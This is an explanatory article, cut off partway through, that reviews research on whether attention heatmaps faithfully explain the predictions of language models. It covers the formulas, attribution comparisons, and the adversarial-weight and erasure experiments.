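# Whether attention weights explain what a transformer is doing

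## What is an attention weight, and what would count as explaining a prediction?

The transformer is the neural network design behind most of today's large language models. It reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer until it can turn one of them into a prediction, such as the next token or the label "negative" for a film review. Attention is the only step at which the vector at one position receives information from other positions. For each such transfer, the model computes an attention weight, a number between zero and one that sets how much the other position contributes.

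The weights going into each position add up to 1, so they are easy to draw. Researchers shade each word by its weight to make a heatmap, which looks like a record of what the model relied on. Since 2019, researchers in language processing have disagreed about whether heatmaps really show this.

The practice of interpreting attention weights is older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added an attention step to a translation network and plotted its weights, English words against French words. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" fell on both English words, which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a translation network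 that used attention without recurrence. They remarked in passing that the design "could yield more interpretable models", and pointed to attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

### One head, written out

Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that run in parallel. For a text of n tokens, let x_j be the vector at position j. A head uses the vectors at source positions j to update the vector at a destination position i, in four steps.

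1. It multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query q_i, and each x_j by two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key k_j and a value v_j. These are shorter than the original vectors: 64 numbers against 512 in the first transformer.
2. It scores each source by the dot product of query and key, s(i,j) = q_i·k_j / √d, where d is the length of the key. Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would make the network hard to train.
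3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, α(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ_m exp(s(i,m)). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix W_O, which restores the full length: y_i = (Σ_j α(i,j)·v_j) W_O.

A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The full table of α(i,j) for one head on one text is that head's attention pattern, and a heatmap shows this table or one of its rows.

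The same computation has a second form, which matters more for this subject than the first. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore moved W_O inside the sum:

y_i = Σ_j α(i,j)·f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here b_V is a constant vector that some implementations add. The transformed value vector f(x_j) is what the head would write at the destination if it gave source j a weight of one. The product α(i,j)·f(x_j) is the weighted contribution, the vector that source j actually adds. A heatmap shows only the weight α(i,j), not the length or direction of f(x_j). If f(x_j) is short enough, source j contributes almost nothing even when its weight is large.

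The weight depends on both the destination, which provides the query, and the sources, which provide the keys. The vector f(x_j) depends only on the source, so a head sends the same vector to every destination that attends to j, scaled by that destination's weight on j.

### From heads to a prediction

Textbooks describe an attention layer as joining the results of all its heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. The heads in a layer therefore work independently of one another.

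They sum into what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream: the running vector at each position, which starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) and to which every layer adds its output. After the attention step a layer normally applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately and adds that result too. GPT-3, a language model of 2020, stacks 96 such layers. At the end the model compares the final vector h with one learned vector W_y for each possible output y. The dot product ℓ_y = h·W_y is the logit of y, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (Normalisation steps rescale the vectors along the way.)

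This makes any one heatmap harder to interpret than it looks. BERT-base, a Google model used in much of the research in this field, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention patterns for a single text, and its design doesn't single out any of them as the model's attention. From the second layer on, x_j is a vector that already contains information from other positions as well as the word at position j, a result of what is known as context mixing. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward whatever the heads do, so the weight a head gives to the position it is updating doesn't measure how much of the old vector survives.

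### The network on which the dispute began

The first systematic tests used something simpler. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks. A recurrent network goes through a text one token at a time and carries a running state along. In a BiLSTM one network runs forwards and the other backwards, and the two states at position t together form the hidden state h_t. A single attention layer then pools the hidden states, and a classifier makes the prediction from the pooled vector:

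α_t = softmax of φ(h_t, Q) over all t;  h_α = Σ_t α_t·h_t;  ŷ = σ(θ·h_α)

Q is a query vector, such as an encoded question in a question-answering task. The function φ scores how well a hidden state matches Q, θ contains the classifier's parameters, and σ converts the classifier's output into one or more probabilities.

If attention weights explain predictions in any model, we would expect them to do so in this one. It has one layer, one destination and one set of weights, so nobody has to choose among 144 heatmaps. It also has no residual stream that bypasses the attention step, so everything that reaches the classifier passes through the weighted sum.

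A large weight on the state at "waste" is hard to interpret as a weight on that word alone, because the state summarises a good part of the sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues, whose encoder was also a pair of recurrent networks, wrote that each of its hidden states contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words nearby. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also built a version in which h_t comes from word t alone, so a weight on the state is a weight on the word.

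### Three readings of one heatmap

Jain and Wallace show a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". Their network gives it 0.01, nearly the most negative score possible, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". A reader could draw three different conclusions from the heatmap.

The most modest claim is that the attention layer read from the hidden state at "waste" and gave it a large share of the weight. This is true by definition, since the weight is a number the network computed and used. The claim concerns one step of the computation and the vectors that enter it.

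A reader may also conclude that the output depended on the word "waste", so that a different word there would have changed the score. The attention weights alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the whole network, from input to output. The hidden state at "waste" may contain much information from neighbouring words, and the hidden states at those words may contain information from "waste".

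The most ambitious conclusion is about why the network called the review negative. Suppose removing "waste" changes the score. The network might have learned that the word is an insult, it might respond only to the phrase "waste of time", or it might count unfavourable words and compare them with favourable ones. Each explanation fits the change in score, but they could predict different scores for the next review.

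Writers easily slip from one of these readings to another. Bahdanau and colleagues first describe α(i,j) as the importance of a hidden state in generating the next word, which is a fair description of the formula. Later they say the same weights show which positions in the source sentence "were considered more important", which turns a claim about hidden states into one about words. Jain and Wallace say they want to know whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction, but much of what they measure is whether the weights agree with the output's dependence on single words. This is a reasonable test, because a weight that fails it can hardly indicate why the model made its prediction, but passing it would be less conclusive.

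### Faithful and plausible explanations

The field's current vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the danger lies in one that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds.

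They derive some rules of method from the distinction. People should not judge faithfulness by eye, because nobody who needs the explanation knows the model's reasoning well enough to check it. Agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important is evidence only of plausibility, since a model may be wrong, or right for odd reasons, and a faithful explanation would have to show that. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlights were meaningless as explanations. A design that its makers call inherently interpretable, as some did with attention, has to pass the same tests as any other.

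What faithfulness consists in is harder to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, often unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

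Taken strictly, the first assumption is doubtful, since two computer programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same result. A heatmap can be faithful only if the last assumption holds, and that assumption fails for a phrase as ordinary as "not good", where the effect of each word depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the last assumption themselves. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any method, so counterexamples will always turn up, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

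Later definitions are more operational. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in training. This definition can be tested, but it makes faithfulness depend on which interventions are chosen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, points out that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy.

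### Gradients, deletions and two scores

The usual proxies for an explanation measure how the output depends on the input words. An attribution method is any procedure that scores each input token by its importance to one output, and attention weights are one of several candidates for those scores.

Gradient attribution scores a token by the derivative of the output with respect to that token's input, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace take the absolute value of this derivative and hold the attention weights fixed while computing it. Leave-one-out deletion removes the token, runs the model again and records the difference in output. For models that output several probabilities, Jain and Wallace measure this difference as half the sum of the absolute changes, so a shift from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.30) counts as 0.20.

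A word's gradient need not match the effect of removing the word, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change and removal is a much larger one. Madsen and colleagues point out that the gradient approximates the effect of removal only if the model behaves almost linearly over that distance, which ordinary training does not ensure.

A deletion test turns the same idea on the explanation itself: remove the tokens that it ranks highest and see how far the output moves. The standard formulas are those of DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the tokens that the explanation selects. Then

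comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability of the model's prediction falls sharply when the selected words are removed. It also has low sufficiency, meaning that the probability falls little when only those words are kept. This often confuses readers, because the name suggests that a higher sufficiency score is better. Either score can be negative, which happens when the model gives its original prediction a higher probability on the reduced text than on the full text.

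In an invented example, a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the review "The cast tries hard, but the film is a waste of time." One explanation selects "waste" and "time". Deleting these two words lowers the probability to 0.40, and keeping only them gives 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A rival explanation selects "cast" and "film". Deleting them gives 0.88 and keeping only them gives 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.35. The first explanation is better on both measures, with higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency. If the review also ended with "and dull besides", deleting "waste" and "time" might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.86, because "dull" also indicates a negative review. Comprehensiveness would then drop to 0.04 even though the two words would still be enough on their own, which is why the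 benchmark reports both numbers.

Attention weights, like gradients, give every token a number but don't select a subset of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top-ranked tokens. They either take as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results. In 2026, Sun still describes the two scores as the common way to test this kind of explanation, but notes that texts with words cut out may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

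The scores also depend on the network under test, so DeYoung and colleagues report what a random ranking of the tokens achieves. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the network performed poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.471. Random rankings still reached a sufficiency of 0.005, which would look close to perfect on its own.

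## Do attention weights agree with other measures of which words matter?

If attention weights explain a prediction, the words with the largest weights should also be important by other measures. Jain and Wallace tested this before their better-known experiments on altering the weights. The test is attractive because it requires no human judgement about which words ought to matter. However, it does require a second measure that is reasonably trustworthy, and much of the later argument is about whether one exists.

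### What they compared

They trained networks on seven text classification tasks, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, single sentences from film reviews), full IMDB reviews, newsgroup posts about either hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries. They also used questions about CNN news stories and three sets of artificial stories (bAbI), as well as SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 tokens in the simplest bAbI set to 2,188 in the discharge summaries of patients with anaemia.

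On each task they compared the BiLSTM with the simpler network in which the hidden state h_t comes from word t alone. They call the simpler network the "average" encoder because it just takes a weighted average of separately processed words and passes it to the classifier.

For every text, they scored each word by its absolute gradient and by leave-one-out deletion. They held the attention weights fixed, so the gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a word if the weights stayed as shown in the heatmap. Leave-one-out measures the change in output as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. This distance runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs that give no probability to any of the same labels. With two labels, it equals the absolute change in the probability of either one.

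To compare a set of scores with the attention weights they used Kendall's τ, which looks only at order. Take every pair of words in the text. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same word higher, and discordant if they don't. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.1 means 55 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for unrelated rankings.

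### Weak agreement, except in the simplest network

The table gives the mean τ between attention weights and each measure for a selection of the tasks. A range covers the different labels.

| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Average encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
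| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the BiLSTM, then, the weights carry some information about importance but not much. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the strength of the correlation. The correlation was about the same size in both datasets, but it was significant for every anaemia summary and for fewer than 60 per cent of SST sentences, because a text of 2,000 words provides far more pairs of words than one of 19. Agreement also varies a good deal between texts. On SST, τ had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the heatmap agrees well with the gradients for some sentences and hardly at all for others.

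Jain and Wallace attribute the weak agreement between attention weights and other measures of word importance to the recurrent encoder, which mixes information from different words before attention is applied. Agreement is much higher with the average encoder, which does not mix the words.

Differentiating the network's formula supports this reading, and also shows that some of the contrast is arithmetic. Write σ′ for the slope of the output function at the prediction. With attention held fixed, the gradient score of word t is

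average encoder: g_t = σ′·α_t·|θ·∂h_t/∂x_t|

BiLSTM: g_t = σ′·|Σ_s α_s·(θ·∂h_s/∂x_t)|

In the average encoder the attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so the two lists could hardly fail to correlate. Leave-one-out has the same property there. Deleting word t and letting the softmax rescale the remaining weights changes the classifier's input θ·h_α by α_t/(1 − α_t)·|θ·h_α − θ·h_t|. In the BiLSTM the gradient for word t sums over the weights on all positions that the word has influenced, and its own α_t is only one of them. The high figures for the average encoder therefore don't show that attention learned anything especially meaningful in that network. They do show where the link between weight and word breaks. (The average encoder classified about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions, so its 0.84 on bAbI describes a network that did the task badly.)

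Critics accepted this half of the paper. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), the best-known reply, calls the correlation experiments convincing and disputes other parts of the paper. One of its own experiments helps explain the lowest figures in the table. When the BiLSTM was retrained with every attention weight fixed at the same value, its F1 score on 20 Newsgroups fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The model barely needed learned attention weights for that task, so it is not surprising that they failed to pick out the important words. This can't be the full explanation, though, because on AG News, a set of news articles, F1 fell even less (from 0.964 to 0.960), yet τ with the gradients was higher, between 0.35 and 0.42.

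### Does τ punish disagreement about words that don't matter?

Most words in a review have little effect on the verdict, so any method will rank them in a largely arbitrary order. Kendall's τ counts a swap between "the" and "of" as heavily as a swap between "the" and "waste". *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example using the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One hypothetical method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the six words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01 and gives "great" 0.80. Anyone would read the two heatmaps as the same explanation. But only six of the 21 pairs of words, those that include "great", are ranked in the same order by both methods, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

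Jain and Wallace knew of this problem but argued that noise of this kind should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet these two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. (SNLI was the exception for leave-one-out.) Noise alone also wouldn't explain why agreement between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher with the average encoder than with the BiLSTM.

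This answer is good but incomplete. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the same output responds to a change in the same word, so they may well agree even about the tiny effects of unimportant words. There is no reason to expect attention weights to match those tiny effects, and a mismatch would lower their τ. Jain and Wallace concede that the weights might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that it is hard to say how many words to include in that group.

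Replacing τ with Pearson's correlation has had mixed results. Jukić and colleagues, who compared gradient-based methods with one another, found higher agreement on every dataset after switching. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which included attention, reports similar results with both measures. Measures that use the size of the scores also have a weakness, since one word with a very large score can determine the result, as "great" does in the example.

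### The other measures disagree as well

Jain and Wallace never claimed that gradients or leave-one-out were ground truth, and they admit that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. One way to interpret a correlation of 0.4 is to compare it with the agreement among respected attribution methods.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared five of them. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a total among contributors. The researchers applied all five, and attention, to 500 test texts from each of five datasets. They tested both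 a BiLSTM, like Jain and Wallace's, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT. Because a transformer has many attention patterns, they condensed DistilBERT's into one score per token with attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers.

| Mean τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

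These averages leave out pairs in which one method is built on the other, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP.

The two columns support different conclusions. On the BiLSTM, attention agrees with the attribution methods less than they agree with one another, as Jain and Wallace had found with cruder measures. On the transformer, the attribution methods agree with one another slightly less than they agree with attention. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, reach a τ of only 0.04 on SST sentences. A low correlation with one of these methods on the transformer is therefore not evidence against attention in particular, because the methods also correlate poorly with one another.

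DistilBERT relied on its attention to make predictions, so unused attention doesn't explain the low agreement between methods about which words mattered. Forcing equal weights on the BiLSTM changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on all five datasets, but it lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by 18 points on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 10 points on SNLI. Model complexity may be part of the reason for the low agreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which studied models of criminal-justice and credit records, also suggests that disagreement may grow as models become more complex.

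The measures may also disagree partly because each hidden state mixes in information from other words. Jukić and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. With the penalty, the average τ among Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP variants rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.60 on IMDB. None of these methods uses attention weights as its scores, so the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed for misleading attention heatmaps seems to affect other measures too.

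When two methods disagree, Jukić and colleagues reason that at least one must be unfaithful, because a trained model can have only one true ranking of its inputs. Neely and colleagues reject that premise. A ranking compresses a model's behaviour into a single list, and several lists may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't obvious which word should rank first. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that agreement works as a test only if one of the methods is already close to ideal.

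Neely and colleagues therefore advise researchers to stop judging explanations by how well they agree with other measures. In 2021 they recommended using established diagnostic tests instead, and in 2022 they added that people should check whether explanations match human intuition for the particular use. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, this second check measures only plausibility.

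### A model small enough to write the answers down

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied the disagreement using a model simple enough that they could derive what each method must return. The model has one layer of attention heads, with no residual connection or feed-forward network. It classifies a review from the attention pattern of a special classification token. A linear layer then turns the result into a score, positive for a good review and negative for a bad one.

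In one of their test reviews, for example, attention averaged over the heads gives the most weight to "popular". Every other method they tried ranks "questionable" higher, and the methods with signed scores, such as LIME, mark that word as counting against the film.

Their formulas explain how this can happen. Take a single head, let v_t be the value at token t and w the weights of the final layer, and write c_t = w·v_t. This number is the score the model would give if token t received all of the attention. The actual score is

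f = Σ_t α_t·c_t

A heatmap of attention weights shows α_t but not c_t. Because α_t is never negative, the heatmap can't show whether a word counts for or against the film. It also can't show whether the word has any effect on the final layer's output.

A common gradient method multiplies the gradient for a token by the token's embedding. With s_t for the attention score before the softmax, and constant terms left out, the formula Lopardo and colleagues prove for the gradient then reduces to

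gradient × input = α_t·[c_t + s_t·(c_t − f)]

The c_t inside the bracket comes from the change in the value. The rest comes from the change in attention, because changing a token also changes how much weight it takes from the others. Jain and Wallace's gradient holds attention fixed, so it would keep only α_t·c_t.

LIME makes many copies of the text with random words replaced by a placeholder, then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words remain. For long texts without repeated words, its coefficients approach

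LIME ≈ 3/2·(α_t·c_t − α°_t·c°_t)

Here α°_t and c°_t are the corresponding quantities for the placeholder at the same position. LIME thus measures a word relative to the placeholder that replaces it, so a different placeholder would give different scores.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose three words have attention scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the placeholder contributes nothing. The model's score is −0.4, which indicates a mildly bad review.

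| Word | α_t | c_t | LIME | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| questionable | 0.3 | −2 | −0.90 | −0.79 |
| fun | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Attention ranks "popular" first. LIME gives it zero because its value adds nothing to the final layer's output. The gradient method gives it a small positive score because more attention to "popular" would mean less attention to "questionable". All three columns are correct calculations on the same model, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, states the general rule that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same output, against the same baseline, under the same kind of change to the input.

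The example also shows that mixing can't explain all of the disagreement. No word's vector contains anything from its neighbours, yet ranking the words by the size of α_t·c_t gives "questionable", "fun", "popular", and the τ between that order and the attention weights is −0.33. The weights can therefore mislead even when each one belongs to a single word, because they leave out what the model does with that word's value. This is presumably also why agreement in Jain and Wallace's average encoder reached only around 0.65 to 0.8 on most tasks.

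Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations offer more insight than attention weights alone. The case is strong for their model, because c_t affects the output and the weights omit it. They are cautious about deeper networks, where their formulas no longer hold. Their only test on a deeper network used a classifier with six layers of six heads and a single negative review. The average attention in the first layer had a Pearson correlation of −0.42 with the LIME scores and 0.67 with their absolute values.

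## Can the attention weights be changed without changing the prediction?

Comparing attention weights with gradients is of little use if the gradients may be unreliable. A more direct test is to change the attention weights in a trained network, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. If a heatmap that highlights "waste" explains why the network called a review negative, moving that weight to other words should affect the prediction.

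### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace first tried the crudest change, which was to randomly shuffle the attention weights among the words while keeping a trained BiLSTM's hidden states fixed. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, again measured as total variation distance. For the film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference for many other texts in which one word had a large weight, the kind of text whose heatmap looks most informative.

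The main exception was the Diabetes dataset, where the network predicts from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient has diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries indicate the diagnosis almost infallibly, so the output drops when those words lose their weight.

The network's formula shows when shuffling the weights can leave the prediction unchanged. As in Lopardo and colleagues' small model, the classifier receives Σ_t α_t·c_t, a weighted average of the scores c_t (here θ·h_t) that the hidden states would give on their own. If the recurrent encoder has spread the evidence so widely that every hidden state supports the same prediction, the c_t are all about equal, and their average is about the same whatever the weights.

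### A search for different weights with the same output

Random shuffles only sample the alternatives. Jain and Wallace next searched, text by text, for the weights that differ most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. They call these adversarial weights. To measure how far two sets of weights α and β lie apart, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½·KL(α‖μ) + ½·KL(β‖μ)

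where μ = (α + β)/2 and KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p_t·ln(p_t/q_t)

The divergence is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both sets. Changing the weights on three words from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives a divergence of 0.31.

The search was allowed to change the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. It often found weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Texts with one dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate than others. The diabetes summaries followed the same pattern as before, with the search finding only weights close to the originals for positive cases but very different ones for negative cases.

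A tolerance of 0.01 is less strict when the prediction is confident. The classifier outputs 0.01 when its input is about −4.6, and any input below about −3.9 gives an output within 0.01 of that. To preserve a confident prediction like this one, the new weights only have to keep the average of the c_t low enough. For an output of 0.50, the same tolerance would let the average move by only 0.04 either way. Some of the search's success therefore comes from measuring change in probabilities, which barely move when the prediction is already close to 0 or 1.

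Some of the alternative weights are also less strange than their divergence from the originals suggests. Chaszczewicz reproduces an example in which the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights favour the second "garden" and the adversarial weights favour the first, but both words name the right answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that many of the question-answering examples are of this type and are unsurprising.

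### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. This doesn't require tracing a vector back to a word, so a failure can't be blamed on the encoder mixing information between words.

Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the classifier on the result. Without the rescaling, the pooled vector would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. The classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. Many of the networks were hierarchical, with one attention layer that pooled the words of each sentence and another that pooled the sentences. Serrano and Smith altered only the last attention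 layer.

Erasing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did, which counts in favour of attention. When it didn't, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. But the difference in effect was often near zero even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. Serrano and Smith report that neither erasure changed the predicted label for 84 to 90 per cent of texts. Erasing the top sentence changed it for 14 per cent of IMDB reviews and 9 to 10 per cent of the texts in the other datasets, while erasing a random sentence changed it for 2 to 5 per cent.

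Redundancy explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the prediction. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because their hierarchical networks typically had ten sentences or fewer to attend to.

To distinguish redundancy from a bad ranking, they erased vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after only a few erasures. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so they compared the attention ranking with three others: a random order, the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

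Ranking by attention usually needed fewer erasures than a random order, but often clearly more than ranking by the gradient. In 10 of the 16 networks that had an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The classifier after the attention layer is linear up to its softmax, so this gradient measures how strongly a vector favours the predicted label per unit of weight. Ranking by the gradient alone did almost as well as ranking by the product of gradient and weight. A heatmap shows only the weight, which was the less useful of the two factors in these networks.

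In 14 of the 24 networks, however, erasing the vector ranked first by attention changed the label more often than erasing the vector ranked first by the gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come from texts in which several vectors have to be erased before the label changes.

The number of vectors that had to be removed to change the label depended heavily on the encoder. In networks that attended directly to words after a recurrent encoder, the label often stayed the same until a large share of the vectors had been removed, even though a softmax typically gives most of the weight to a few. With a convolutional encoder, in which each vector takes in at most two neighbours on either side, the label changed much sooner. Without an encoder it changed sooner still, and in that case ranking the vectors by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This fits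 the explanation for the shuffling results, in which a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over so many positions that no small set of them determines the label.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise two objections to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. One is that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the network, because the layer that computes them was trained together with the encoder and the classifier. Jain and Wallace replaced this layer's output with weights it might never produce, chosen separately for each text. They did not show that any single network produces such weights across a dataset. They also acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

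The other objection is that one explanation can be good even if others exist. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the network reduces their weighted sum to a single number, so other weights will nearly always lead to the same number. Finding them reveals little about the weights the network actually used. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They hold that a model should highlight all plausible explanations if there are several, but they allow that others may be content with one that is sufficient.

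The disagreement depends on what a reader concludes from the heatmap. A reader who concludes only that the highlighted words were enough for the verdict can ignore other words that would also have been enough. But to conclude that the verdict depended on "waste" rather than "was", the reader needs the prediction to change when the attention moves to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter grant this, writing that if explaining means making the link between input and output understandable for the model as a whole, then the demand for exclusivity is well defined and Jain and Wallace's framework has value as a concept.

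Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests, all on BiLSTMs that choose between two labels. In the simplest, they retrained the models with equal attention weights. This barely changed F1 on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, but lowered it from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia summaries. F1 fell by 0.023 on IMDB and 0.009 on SST. They dropped the two news datasets from the later tests, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of the evidence against attention, but someone reading a heatmap still can't tell from it whether the network needed its attention layer.

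Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary when no one is deliberately changing them. The weights hardly varied on SST but varied a lot on negative diabetes cases, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases are weaker evidence than they seem.

### An adversary that is a real network

Their most important test answered their own first objection. They trained a complete second network to imitate the predictions of the first while attending elsewhere. For each text, training minimised

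TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(α_a‖α_b)

where b is the original network, a is the adversary, and TVD is the total variation distance between their outputs. A larger λ puts more pressure on the adversary to choose different weights.

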